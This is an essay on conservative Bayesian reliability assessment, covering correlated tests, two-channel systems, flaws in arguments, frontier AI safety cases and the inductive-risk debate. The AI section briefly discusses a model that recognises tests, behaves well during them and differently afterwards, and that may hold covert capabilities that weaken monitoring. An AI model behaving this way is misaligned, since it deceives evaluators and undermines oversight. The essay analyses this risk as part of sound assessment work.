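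Much of the benefit depends on the assumption that cars improve faster once they are in use. If simulations and test tracks could improve them just as fast, waiting would do less harm. The policy also requires someone to know that a car is 10% safer, which is hard to establish because deaths are so rare. A car that was exactly 10% safer would have to drive about 25 billion miles, with some 240 deaths, to have an even chance of passing a classical statistical test that it was safer at all. A regulator acting earlier would have to rely on other evidence, and could mistakenly approve a car that was more dangerous than human drivers. Introducing the cars in small numbers limits the harm from such a mistake, but it also delays the benefit.

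Waymo has since reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes, which exceeds the 75% threshold. The company estimated that its cars had avoided 841 injuries in 271 million miles, or about three per million miles. If human drivers would otherwise have driven those miles, then by this estimate keeping the cars off the road would have caused 841 more injuries. Waymo built this record by operating on public roads, so a regulator who had demanded the same record before allowing any driverless service could never have received it.

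## What is left of the guarantee when the model is wrong or missing?

The theorems of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) guarantee a conservative result only if demands are independent, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is constant, the tests resemble real use and reveal every failure, and the partial prior is justified.

If a premise is false, the error can be optimistic, and the assessor cannot detect this from the calculation. Suppose the assessor in the 90% example had grounds for only 80% confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴. After 830 failure-free demands, the assessor reports 95% confidence in a bound of 10⁻³, but only 89% is justified. Unrepresentative tests can cause larger errors. If 1% of real demands involve a sensor fault that the test generator never produces, a program that fails on exactly those demands has a pfd of 0.01 and passes every test.

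### Tests that succeed or fail together

Independence is a reasonable assumption for a reactor's shutdown system, because demands are rare and the system returns to its normal state between them. It is less reasonable for a car that enters fog and makes several mistakes in a row, or for a program whose first failure corrupts its memory. Successes can also cluster if the tests all happen to be easy or the testers' method of recognising failures is faulty.

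Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extended CBI to an assessor who suspects such clustering but isn't sure of it. They used a model that Jerome Klotz published in 1973, which has two unknowns. One is the pfd, x, and the other is λ, the chance that a failure on one demand is followed by a failure on the next. To keep the overall failure rate at x, the chance of a failure straight after a success must be (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). The chance of passing n demands in a row is therefore

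(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

When λ equals x, the demands are independent and the probability of passing all n of them is (1 − x)ⁿ. When λ is higher, outcomes cluster. At λ = 1 they are all the same, so the system passes every demand with probability 1 − x, however many there are. A system with a pfd of 10⁻³ would then have a 99.9% chance of passing a million demands.

The assessor adds one statement to the partial prior, a probability φ that the outcomes are positively correlated. With confidence θ that the pfd is at most g, the guaranteed confidence in a weaker bound b after n successes is

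θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ + φ(1 − b)]

This version leaves out negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate. The last term in the denominator represents the correlated case and does not shrink as n grows. The table applies the formula to the 90% example, with a bound of 10⁻³.

| Failure-free demands | Confidence if φ = 0 | If φ = 0.1% | If φ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
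| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 830 | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| 3,000 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| 10,000 | 99.999% | 99.7% | 97.1% |
| 50,000 | almost 100% | 85.9% | 37.8% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 3.9% | 0.4% |

With 1% doubt about independence, confidence peaks at 98.1% after about 4,400 successes. It falls back to its pre-testing level of 90% after about 23,000, and further successes push it below that level. This happens because the worst case puts the favourable belief at a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁴. A system with that pfd would pass 100,000 independent demands only about once in 22,000 attempts, whereas a much worse system would almost always pass them if the tests were perfectly correlated.

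Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall with three smooth priors, each with a mean pfd of 10⁻⁴, and a 5% belief in positive correlation. They proved that with such priors, any belief in positive correlation eventually drives the guaranteed confidence towards zero. Belief in negative correlation made no visible difference. Negative correlation might arise if testers deliberately mixed hard demands with easy ones, but then some failures should have appeared, so a long record without failures counts against it.

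The damage also depends on what the assessor wants to claim. In a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) calculated the bound an assessor could support with 99% confidence after 100,000 successes. Under independence, the bound was 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. When the assessor assigned a 0.35% probability to positive correlation, it was 0.1, about two thousand times higher.

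A small increase in φ can make the 99% bound jump. In the 90% example after 10,000 successes, the bound is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ under independence and 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ if φ is 0.3%, but 0.16 if φ is 0.4%. At 0.4%, the correlated case alone accounts for more than 1% of the remaining belief, and perfectly correlated tests would be likely to expose the system only if its pfd were very high. Confidence in the fixed bound of 10⁻³ falls only from 99.1% to 98.8% as φ rises from 0.3% to 0.4%. An assessor who reports only that confidence could conclude that the doubt about independence is trivial, while one who reports only the 99% bound could conclude that it is fatal to the claim.

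### How strong would the correlation have to be?

These results are so severe because the theorem allows any positive correlation to be total. If the assessor can limit its strength, most of the problem disappears. Suppose the assessor has grounds for saying that a failure would be followed by another at most half the time. In the 90% example with φ at 1%, the guaranteed confidence after 10,000 successes rises from 97.1% to 99.98%, and it keeps rising with further successes.

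In the model, a system that only just breaks the bound moves from success to failure at a rate of about (1 − λ)b per demand. If that rate is higher than g, a clean record counts against the bad system faster than against the good one, so testing helps in the long run. In the example, this is true when λ is below 1 − 10⁻⁴/10⁻³, or 0.9. Salako and Zhao note that earlier classical work by Chen and Mills also found that a modest positive correlation gave bounds close to those under independence.

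A possibly perfect system is also safe from the collapse. If the assessor's 90% is confidence in a pfd of zero, no clean record is too long to be credible, and the guaranteed confidence approaches

θ / [θ + (1 − b)φ]

With φ at 1%, that is 98.9%. More tests cannot raise it, because a perfect system and a bad one with perfectly correlated tests would both produce an endless run of successes.

A failure can help an assessor gain confidence, because a failure followed by a success shows that the outcomes are not perfectly correlated. Enough later successes can then bring confidence close to 100%. Salako and Zhao show this for a driverless car with a small number of fatal events, though each one greatly increases the mileage required. But if the failures are isolated and the assessor's belief in positive correlation is at least as large as the confidence in the design goal, the guaranteed confidence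 is zero and stays there.

Assuming independence gives an overly optimistic result when outcomes cluster strongly and the record is long. A record with no failures cannot reveal this error, because it cannot show whether failures cluster. Testers need other evidence, which they can get, for example, by planting known faults in a copy of the program and checking that the tests catch them. In the Klotz model, the type and strength of the correlation stay fixed, so it leaves out software updates and bad weather that returns every winter. Salako and Zhao advise assessors who doubt the model to repeat the calculation with a slightly more general one.

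### One box or two channels

A model can also leave out the system's structure. For a protection system with two channels, an assessor can keep a record for each channel, or treat the system as one box and record only whether the whole system worked. The one-box model needs less data, but *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* (Popov, 2021) shows that it can be more optimistic than the model with separate channels.

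Suppose channel A has a known probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³, and channel B has a 50% chance of being perfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the cautious assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Suppose also that it fails at no other time. The system then handles 1,000 demands with no failure in either channel.

In the one-box model, the system's pfd is either 0 or 10⁻³. A perfect system was certain to produce this record and an imperfect one had a 37% chance, so the probability that the system is perfect rises from 50% to 73%. The channel model also uses the fact that A never failed. A had a 37% chance of never failing whether or not B was perfect, and an imperfect B had no occasion to fail while A worked. The record is therefore equally likely in both cases, and the probability that the system is perfect stays at 50%. The system's mean pfd is then 5 × 10⁻⁴, almost twice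 the one-box figure of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴.

Popov ran a fuller example with 5,000 tests and an uncertain pfd for A, and the one-box model again gave the most optimistic answer. The gap is wider if B fails alone. That failure proves B imperfect, but the one-box model counts the demand as a success, which raises the probability it assigns to the system being perfect.

The channel model also breaks down if A fails alone, because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The assessor must then conclude that B is perfect and that the system can never fail. Popov calls this result counterintuitive and a sign that the conservative model is a problem. Assuming that an imperfect B must fail is the same mistake as fixing the doubtful tenth at a pfd of 1.

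Searching for the worst case avoids this problem. We can assume that an imperfect B fails on a fraction q of A's failures instead of all of them. After A fails once while B works, the most pessimistic q in this example is about 0.59, which gives the system a mean pfd of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ rather than zero.

Neither model is always more cautious than the other. In earlier work, Popov and colleagues found examples in both directions. An assessor could tell from a log of each channel's failures whether the one-box model is optimistic or pessimistic for a particular system, but not from the system's record alone.

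### A flaw in the argument itself

Each of these repairs deals with an assumption that somebody has identified. An argument can also be wrong in ways that nobody has thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the figure really applies only if the argument is watertight. The underlying theory could be flawed, the model could leave out something important, or someone could have made a mistake in the calculation. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

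P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The calculation gives only P(X | A). When that number is tiny, the second part of the sum can account for most of the total, as it did for the new aircraft type.

Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Some people feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for this, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, put it below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Suppose, for illustration, that one such safety argument in a thousand is flawed, and that a flawed one leaves a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. The total probability of disaster is then about 10⁻⁹.

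This does not mean that the collider was dangerous, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion and the one-in-a-million figure is invented. But when an estimate is very small, leaving out the second part of the sum can cause a serious error only by understating the risk. A flaw in an argument for 10⁻⁴⁰ might mean that the true risk is lower, which would hardly matter, or higher by many orders of magnitude. With an estimate of 30%, a flaw could make a large difference either way.

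One way to estimate the probability that an argument is flawed is to look at the record of similar arguments. If all n of them were sound, the chance that the next one is flawed is 1/(n + 2), by the same rule as for a development method that has never failed. A thousand sound arguments bring that chance down to about one in a thousand, and reaching 10⁻⁹ would take about a billion. No field has a record that long, so the risk calculated from the physics can be much smaller than the chance that the physics is wrong.

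Such records also understate how often arguments about rare disasters are flawed, because they include only the flaws people have found and these arguments are seldom tested. If someone claims a yearly risk of 10⁻⁹ and the truth is 10⁻⁶, a thousand years without a disaster would be unsurprising either way. A comparison with ordinary scientific papers may overstate the rate of flaws if more people have checked the safety argument.

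Reviewers can also look for errors in the argument itself. Suppose two teams check it separately. The first finds ten errors, and the second finds four of those ten plus four others. The second team seems to catch about 40% of errors, so its eight suggest a total of about 20, of which both teams missed six. This estimate is too low if some errors are much harder to see than others, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. It also doesn't show whether any of the missed errors would overturn the conclusion.

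The probability of X if the argument is flawed, P(X | not A), is usually harder to judge than the probability of a flaw. To limit P(X | not A), the assessor needs a backup claim, as for aircraft. Without one, the upper bound on the risk is at least the probability that the argument is flawed.

### Putting a number on an AI safety case

The collider argument began with a calculated probability, but safety claims about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, are often not based on a failure rate. Nobody can sample independent catastrophes, or count the requests in which a model might help with a cyberattack that no one has invented yet. Developers instead assemble evidence into an argument and judge how strong it is.

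In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to turn such judgements into a number. They applied an assurance method called Assurance 2.0 to a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the necessary abilities. They quantified one part of the argument, the claim that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. This requires monitoring to detect every novel attack within one day, staff to update the safety case within five more days, and the developer to shut down access within one more. Four further claims justify the steps of the argument.

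For illustration, they gave the three main claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. Adding up the doubts in all seven claims gave a guaranteed confidence of zero, while multiplying the probabilities gave 20%. They then asked how good the parts would have to be for 95% confidence in the whole. With seven equal probabilities p, the two methods require

7p − 6 = 0.95 and p⁷ = 0.95

Both give about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues think that figure would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of the claims, and these claims were only a small part of a full safety case.

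If the seven probabilities are right, adding the doubts can err only towards pessimism, however the claims are connected. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the claims are independent, which Barrett and colleagues doubt because the same budget and team may support monitoring, revision and shutdown. Since every claim has to be true, the product is too pessimistic if the claims tend to fail together. In the extreme case, where the weakest claim is false whenever any other claim is, confidence would be 60%, the probability of the weakest claim. The product would be too optimistic if the failure of one claim tended to make the others less likely to fail.

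A larger optimistic error can come from what a safety case leaves out. Every added claim lowers the calculated confidence, so a thorough case scores worse than a thin one. Seven claims at 99% each give a product of 93%. Deleting three of them raises it to 96% without making the model any safer. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors compensate by adjusting the figures by hand, but Barrett and colleagues describe such adjustments as ad hoc and subjective, and nothing prevents an assessor from adjusting too far.

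The probabilities for the individual claims aren't guaranteed to err in a particular direction either. Barrett and colleagues propose estimating them with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and revise them over several rounds, with language models playing all the experts. Other people can repeat this procedure, which is hard to do with a human panel. But repeating it can produce the same error each time, and language models with similar training may share a mistake.

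Experience could correct some of the numbers. A developer can rehearse a shutdown and time it, or measure how long staff take to revise a safety case. The claim about monitoring is harder to check because a missed attack may leave no record. Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem when they considered how to assess the remaining doubt about monitoring. They would have to estimate the harm from attacks that nobody can yet describe, and the safety case relied on monitoring because nobody could describe them.

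### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

One response is to act as if the dangerous capability were present. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards meant to prevent catastrophic misuse and theft of the model. The company had not determined that the model required them. It had decided that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but the new one did so much better on the relevant tests that Anthropic "could not rule out the need". Anthropic explained that its policy allows it to use a higher standard than it is sure is necessary.

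This rule errs towards pessimism about capability. If Opus 4 lacked the dangerous ability, the company spent effort on protection it did not need, and better tests could later show that. The rule does not make the claim about the safeguards conservative. They might be too weak for the capability they are meant to contain, and a successful theft or a way round the filters would show that the claim was optimistic. The earlier decision about Sonnet 3.7 could also have been optimistic, because it relied on tests to find what the model could do.

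Capability tests and reliability tests differ in what a good result proves. A model that completes a task has the ability, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have it without the testers managing to draw it out. Barrett and colleagues include this second possibility in their checklist of reasons to doubt a safety case. Treating a failed task as proof of inability therefore risks an optimistic error.

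Tests can also be too easy to show the limit of a model's capabilities. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not put an upper bound on its capabilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend from earlier models and on a little extra information from Anthropic. That judgement could be too optimistic if Mythos 5's capabilities had jumped above the trend, and only harder tasks or real research work would show whether they had.

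METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with access to extensive non-public data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. Wrongly judging that the threshold had not been crossed would be an optimistic error even if the risk was low, because the warning would come late.

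### Reviewing a claim of low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also argues that the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is low. Most of the argument's eight main claims use words such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely" and give no failure rate that a theorem could bound.

Four lines of evidence support the claim that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Two of them, experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones, suggest that it is "unlikely". The other two concern training and suggest only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can support a stronger conclusion than any one alone, but only to the extent that they would not all fail for the same reason.

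One possible shared reason is that a model that recognises a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards. This would weaken the evidence from both the assessment of the current models and the good record of earlier ones, as far as that record came from similar tests. It is an extreme case of correlated successes, because a dangerous model would pass however many tests the developer ran. If we put 90% of our belief on a model that never misbehaves and 1% on a dangerous one that always passes, the limit in Salako and Zhao's model is again about 99%. Both inputs are invented, and nobody knows what the second should be for a real model.

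Anthropic lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, that they might have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that some misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. All of these are reasons the risk could be higher than the report's estimate.

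In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

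The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing. If the internal report omitted bad news, the reviewers could have missed it too.

Their reason for agreeing, the model's limited capability, also weakens as models become more capable, even if the safeguards stay just as good. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. To find out, the company would need to test the methods on cases where the risk is known to be high.

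## Should caution go into the estimate or into the decision?

If an assessor can justify a full probability distribution for a risk, caution should go into the decision, because people who face different consequences from errors can all use the same distribution. Often the assessor cannot justify one, because scientists make many choices that never appear in a distribution, and sometimes the evidence does not determine which distribution is right.

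### How a cautious estimate hides a decision

Suppose a chemical plant must store enough absorbent to soak up whatever an accident releases, and nobody knows how much that will be. Each kilogram too few costs 99 times as much as each kilogram too many. If the plant already plans to store r kilograms, one more saves 99 if the release is larger than r and wastes 1 if it is not. Buying it is worthwhile as long as

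99 × P(release > r) > P(release ≤ r)

The two sides are equal when there is a 99% chance that the release is r or less, so the best amount to store is the 99th percentile of the release. Lancaster University's course notes *Week 5 Bayesian statistics* give the general rule. If understating the true value causes a loss of K₁ per unit and overstating it causes a loss of K₂ per unit, the best single estimate is the figure that the true value has a K₁/(K₁ + K₂) chance of being at or below. When the two losses are equal, that figure is the median.

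The next table applies the rule to an assessor whose median estimate of the release is 100 kg. The assessor's distribution is lognormal, with about a two-in-three chance that the true figure is within a factor of three of the median.

| Cost of a kilogram too few, relative to one too many | Best percentile | Amount to store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 100 kg |
| 4 | 80th | 250 kg |
| 19 | 95th | 610 kg |
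| 99 | 99th | 1,290 kg |

All four amounts follow from the same beliefs about the same accident and differ only because the costs differ. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) applies this reasoning to renewable energy, where an electricity trader and a grid operator need different percentiles of the same forecast. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) concludes that the forecast is the whole distribution and that choosing a single number from it is a decision.

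An assessor who reports 1,290 kg as "the conservative estimate" has chosen the safety margin for every plant that uses the figure. A plant with a cost ratio of 4 would then store five times as much as it should. A plant with a ratio of 99 might do worse. If its managers mistook the figure for a median, they would add their own margin to the one already included and store about 16,600 kg.

A standard safety factor does not solve the problem either. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* shows that when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other, the best forecast is deliberately biased, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. In the absorbent example, the 99th percentile is about 13 times the median, but it would be 2.6 times the median if the assessor were uncertain by a factor of only 1.5.

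The percentile rule applies when someone has to match an amount to an unknown quantity, not when an operator has to choose between running a reactor and shutting it down. If a meltdown would cost 10,000 times as much as a shutdown, shutting down is worthwhile once the probability of a meltdown exceeds 1 in 10,000. That threshold already accounts for the unequal costs. If the assessor also multiplies the probability by ten to be careful, the operator will shut the plant down at a true probability of 1 in 100,000, when the shutdown costs ten times the expected loss it prevents.

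When the probability itself is uncertain, this calculation should use its mean. The mean includes the assessor's doubts in proportion to their weight, so using it is not lenient. In the 90% example, those doubts can make up most of the mean.

Assessors also need to know which number people want from them. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated three people forecasting a volatile asset price. One was a statistician who knew how the computer generated the prices. Another always gave the same very high forecast, and the third always gave the same very low one. The low forecaster narrowly beat the statistician on average absolute error, and the high forecaster did best when error was measured relative to the forecast. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast should either announce the scoring rule in advance or ask for a named feature of the distribution,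 such as its mean or a percentile. A regulator can follow this advice by asking for a 99th percentile instead of a "conservative" figure.

The National Research Council suggested summarizing a cancer risk by the mean of its highest 5% of values, a measure known in finance as conditional value-at-risk. This measure is harder to check than some others because, as Gneiting notes, no scoring rule always gives honest reports of it the best average score.

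### Can scientists leave the decision to others?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists cannot describe a risk without judging how bad a mistake would be, though the argument so far has assumed they can. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on the consequences of being wrong. We want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had required before they set off the first atomic explosion.

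Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would involve value judgements, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. Suppose the batch has a 99.9% chance of being safe, and the doctor needs 99.99% but the vet needs only 99%. Accepting the batch as safe would mislead the doctor, while rejecting it would lead the vet to throw away a vaccine that was good enough. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be too strict for those with less at stake. The scientist should report 99.9% and let each of them decide.

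Rudner had already argued that to report a probability of 99.9%, a scientist must first accept the hypothesis that it is 99.9%, which takes another judgement about whether the evidence is sufficient. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. His reply is reasonable for a private degree of belief, since people can offer odds of 4 to 1 without first researching their own confidence. It is less convincing for a published figure, because somebody has to decide when to stop checking it. Jeffrey considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that physics books state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

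Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended Rudner's argument to choices scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. Many of her examples come from a study of dioxin that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They dosed rats for two years, with about 50 females in each group, and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists have since examined the same slides at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In the 1990 review, which the paper industry had requested, seven experts could not agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that review.

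A pathologist who classifies every borderline slide as harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, and one who classifies them all as cancer will tend to make it look more dangerous. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally spread such errors evenly across the dose groups, but it could not do so here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the liver and most of the borderline slides came from those groups. The pathologists therefore knew whether their mistakes would make the regulations stricter or looser.

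Scientists also had to decide whether dioxin has a safe dose. The rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of tumours, which could mean the dose was harmless or the group was too small to reveal the harm. If the dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, a group of 50 would contain no extra case about 60% of the time. Countries that assumed a safe threshold allowed about 100 times more dioxin in the environment than countries that did not. Larger groups would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

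Douglas concludes that scientists must weigh the consequences of error whenever they can foresee them. She does not think this lets them believe what they like. Wanting dioxin to be harmless is no evidence that it is, and if there is almost no chance of error, the consequences hardly matter.

A follower of Jeffrey could answer that the pathologists should have published all seven readings, and that the toxicologists should have published their results with and without a threshold. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) defends this approach in general. It argues that scientists can avoid value-laden choices by stating their uncertainties explicitly, and gives the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as an example. *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (MacGillivray, 2019) likewise defends value-neutral risk assessment, in which scientists try several models and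 assumptions and pass the results to a decision analysis where the values are explicit.

Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply that somebody still has to choose which models to try, how many, and which data to trust, and that no formal method makes all these choices. They are right that some judgement always remains. Reporting every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten choices with two options each give 1,024 results. But a scientist can usually report both results for the few choices that matter most, such as the assumption that changed the dioxin limits a hundredfold.

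The ideal of value-free science can survive this if it is modest enough. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, states the ideal as a rule that scientists should avoid significant value judgements "as much as possible", which allows for judgements they cannot avoid. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, also uses theories of rational belief to renew the defence of Jeffrey's answer.

Much depends on whom the scientist is addressing. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers to policymakers cannot avoid value judgements, partly because of the form in which they must report their results. For example, an adviser who has to rate a borderline risk as "low", "medium" or "high" must choose between possibly overstating it and possibly understating it. Stephen John, by contrast, argues that Rudner's kind of argument does not apply when scientists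 address the public. Jeffrey's example suggests one reason, since the public includes both the doctor and the vet, for whom the same error would have different consequences.

Even when a judgement is unavoidable, it need not be the scientist's own. MacGillivray asks what authority scientists have to rank social consequences. Hicks and his co-authors answer that scientists can use values the public has endorsed, for instance through elected officials or an agency's legal duty to protect health. A regulator could announce that it considers understating a risk 19 times as bad as overstating it. A pathologist could then classify borderline slides by that ratio and record that the ratio was used. This would also answer the complaint, in an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, that cautious models in American risk assessments "intermingle important policy judgments with science".

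### When the evidence supports many distributions

Jeffrey's solution requires a probability to report, but Hicks and colleagues object that people's degrees of belief are often too indefinite to provide one. Regulators have met the same problem. The National Research Council said in 1983 that risk assessment should describe health effects as accurately as possible, but the National Academies later observed that this gives no guidance when there is no scientific basis for choosing between assumptions.

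One response is to keep every prior that fits the evidence and report the whole range of results, as in robust Bayesian analysis. In the 90% example after 1,000 failure-free demands, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is between 88.1% and 100%. A regulator that requires 85% can therefore accept the system without choosing a prior. If the regulator requires 90%, the system passes under some priors and fails under others, so the decision needs a further rule.

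Γ-maximin is such a rule, where Γ (gamma) is the set of priors. The decision-maker finds the lowest expected result that any prior in the set gives for each possible act, then chooses the act whose lowest expected result is highest. This is ordinary Bayesian decision-making when the set contains only one prior. If the set contained every conceivable prior, no record could ever justify accepting a system, because some priors would make failure on the next demand nearly certain.

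Salako and Muhammad describe conservative Bayesian inference as a special case of this rule with two acts, accepting the system or rejecting it. The value of accepting is the system's unknown chance of surviving the next m demands. The value of rejecting is fixed at the lowest chance of survival the regulator would tolerate. The regulator therefore accepts the system if its worst-case chance of survival is above that limit. In the example, the guaranteed 88.1% is enough for a limit of 85% but not 90%.

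Giving rejection a fixed value treats it as free of uncertainty, but rejecting a new shutdown system may mean keeping an old one whose reliability is also uncertain. If the old system's worst-case chance of survival is 80%, applying Γ-maximin to both systems favours the new one, even though the new one fails the 90% limit. The regulator needs a worst case for each option to make this comparison, but the usual safety case covers only the new system.

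Reporting only the worst case can hide a decision, just as reporting a 99th percentile can. A regulator who receives only the lower end of the range, 88.1%, may mistake it for a best estimate and add a further margin. With both ends, the regulator can see that 88.1% is the lowest figure the evidence allows.

### Is it reasonable to plan for the worst prior?

Jeffrey criticised the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, a close relative of Γ-maximin that minimises the greatest possible risk. Wald had shown that following this rule usually amounts to adopting the least favourable prior, as if an intelligent and hostile Nature had picked it. But people value different things, so each person following the rule would assume a world arranged to hurt them in particular. In conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case prior likewise changes with the quantity of interest. Wald argued that since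 nobody knows what Nature has chosen, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature were hostile. Jeffrey conceded that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but said that nobody had explained when.

In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor can accept a system without believing the worst prior. If the system is acceptable under that prior, it is acceptable under every prior in the set, so the decision does not depend on which one is right. A rejection can depend on which prior is right, because the system may be unacceptable only under a small group of unusual priors.

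Suppose the old system in the 90% example is known to have an 88.5% chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands, and the new one is guaranteed at least an 88.1% chance after its 1,000 successes. Γ-maximin selects the old system because it uses only the worst case, however narrow the conditions that produce it. Consider the priors that put the favourable 90% of the belief at one value and the doubtful 10% at another. These priors give the new system less than 88.5% only if the favourable value is within 5% of 10⁻⁴ and the doubtful one is between about 0.0005 and 0.0014. If the favourable value were 5 × 10⁻⁵, the new system's chance would be at least 92.6%.

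Defenders of the rule can reply that calling a prior implausible itself requires evidence. An assessor who could say how plausible each prior was could use those weights to average them into a single prior, and would not need Γ-maximin. An assessor with weaker grounds, such as good reason to think that the pfd is probably well below 10⁻⁴, can add that statement to the partial prior. If the assessor can do neither, the new system's advantage is only a hunch. This reply is good as far as the evidence goes, but it does not show that a regulator should always choose the system with the better worst case when the worst cases are 0.4 percentage points apart and the new system could be nearly perfect.

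### The verdict depends on where the lines are

Another difficulty is that the number of failure-free demands required under Salako and Muhammad's three-range version of the uniform prior depends on the dividing line between the upper two ranges. For about a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands, the system needs 46,861 failure-free demands with the line at 10⁻⁴, 39,294 with it at 2 × 10⁻⁵, and 40,440 with it at 10⁻⁵.

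A system that has passed 40,000 demands would therefore be acceptable to an assessor who drew the line at 2 × 10⁻⁵ but not to one who drew it at either of the other two points, even though all three partial priors are true of the same uniform prior. After a single failure, the position of the line can matter even more. Enough further successes will eventually meet the requirement if the line is at 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, but no number of successes will if it is at 2.2 × 10⁻⁴.

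The assessor can reduce this arbitrariness by using all the justified lines together. Every prior that satisfies all three sets of probabilities also satisfies the set with the line at 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the combined requirement cannot exceed 39,294 demands. Two assessors who can justify different statements will still reach different verdicts, as they should. But an assessor who can justify many statements can influence the verdict by choosing which few to report, so someone should check that choice before the tests begin.

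### When new evidence widens the range

An assessor who uses a set of priors can become less certain after learning something new, whatever it turns out to be. Statisticians call this dilation. Suppose that exactly 90% of a manufacturer's shutdown units are sound. Half the units have a green seal and half a red one, and nobody knows whether colour is related to soundness. The table gives the two extreme possibilities.

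| Possibility | Chance that a green unit is sound | Chance that a red unit is sound |
|---|---|---|
| All the faulty units are green | 80% | 100% |
| All the faulty units are red | 100% | 80% |

Before looking at the seal, an inspector is exactly 90% confident that a unit is sound. Seeing the seal, whether it is green or red, widens that to a range of 80% to 100%. An inspector who requires at least 85% confidence and judges by the low end of the range would approve the unit without looking but reject it after seeing either colour, and so would do better not to look, even though the information is free.

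This cannot happen with a single prior. The confidence before looking is the average of the two possible confidences afterwards, so if one colour lowers it, the other must raise it. Each row of the table averages 90%. The worst-case figure falls for both colours because each colour's worst case comes from a different row.

Dilation also occurs in conservative Bayesian inference. In one example of a driverless car in two cities, a single mile without a death in City A lowered the guaranteed confidence about City B from 90% to 88.9%. A death on that mile would have lowered it almost to zero, so the guarantee would have fallen either way.

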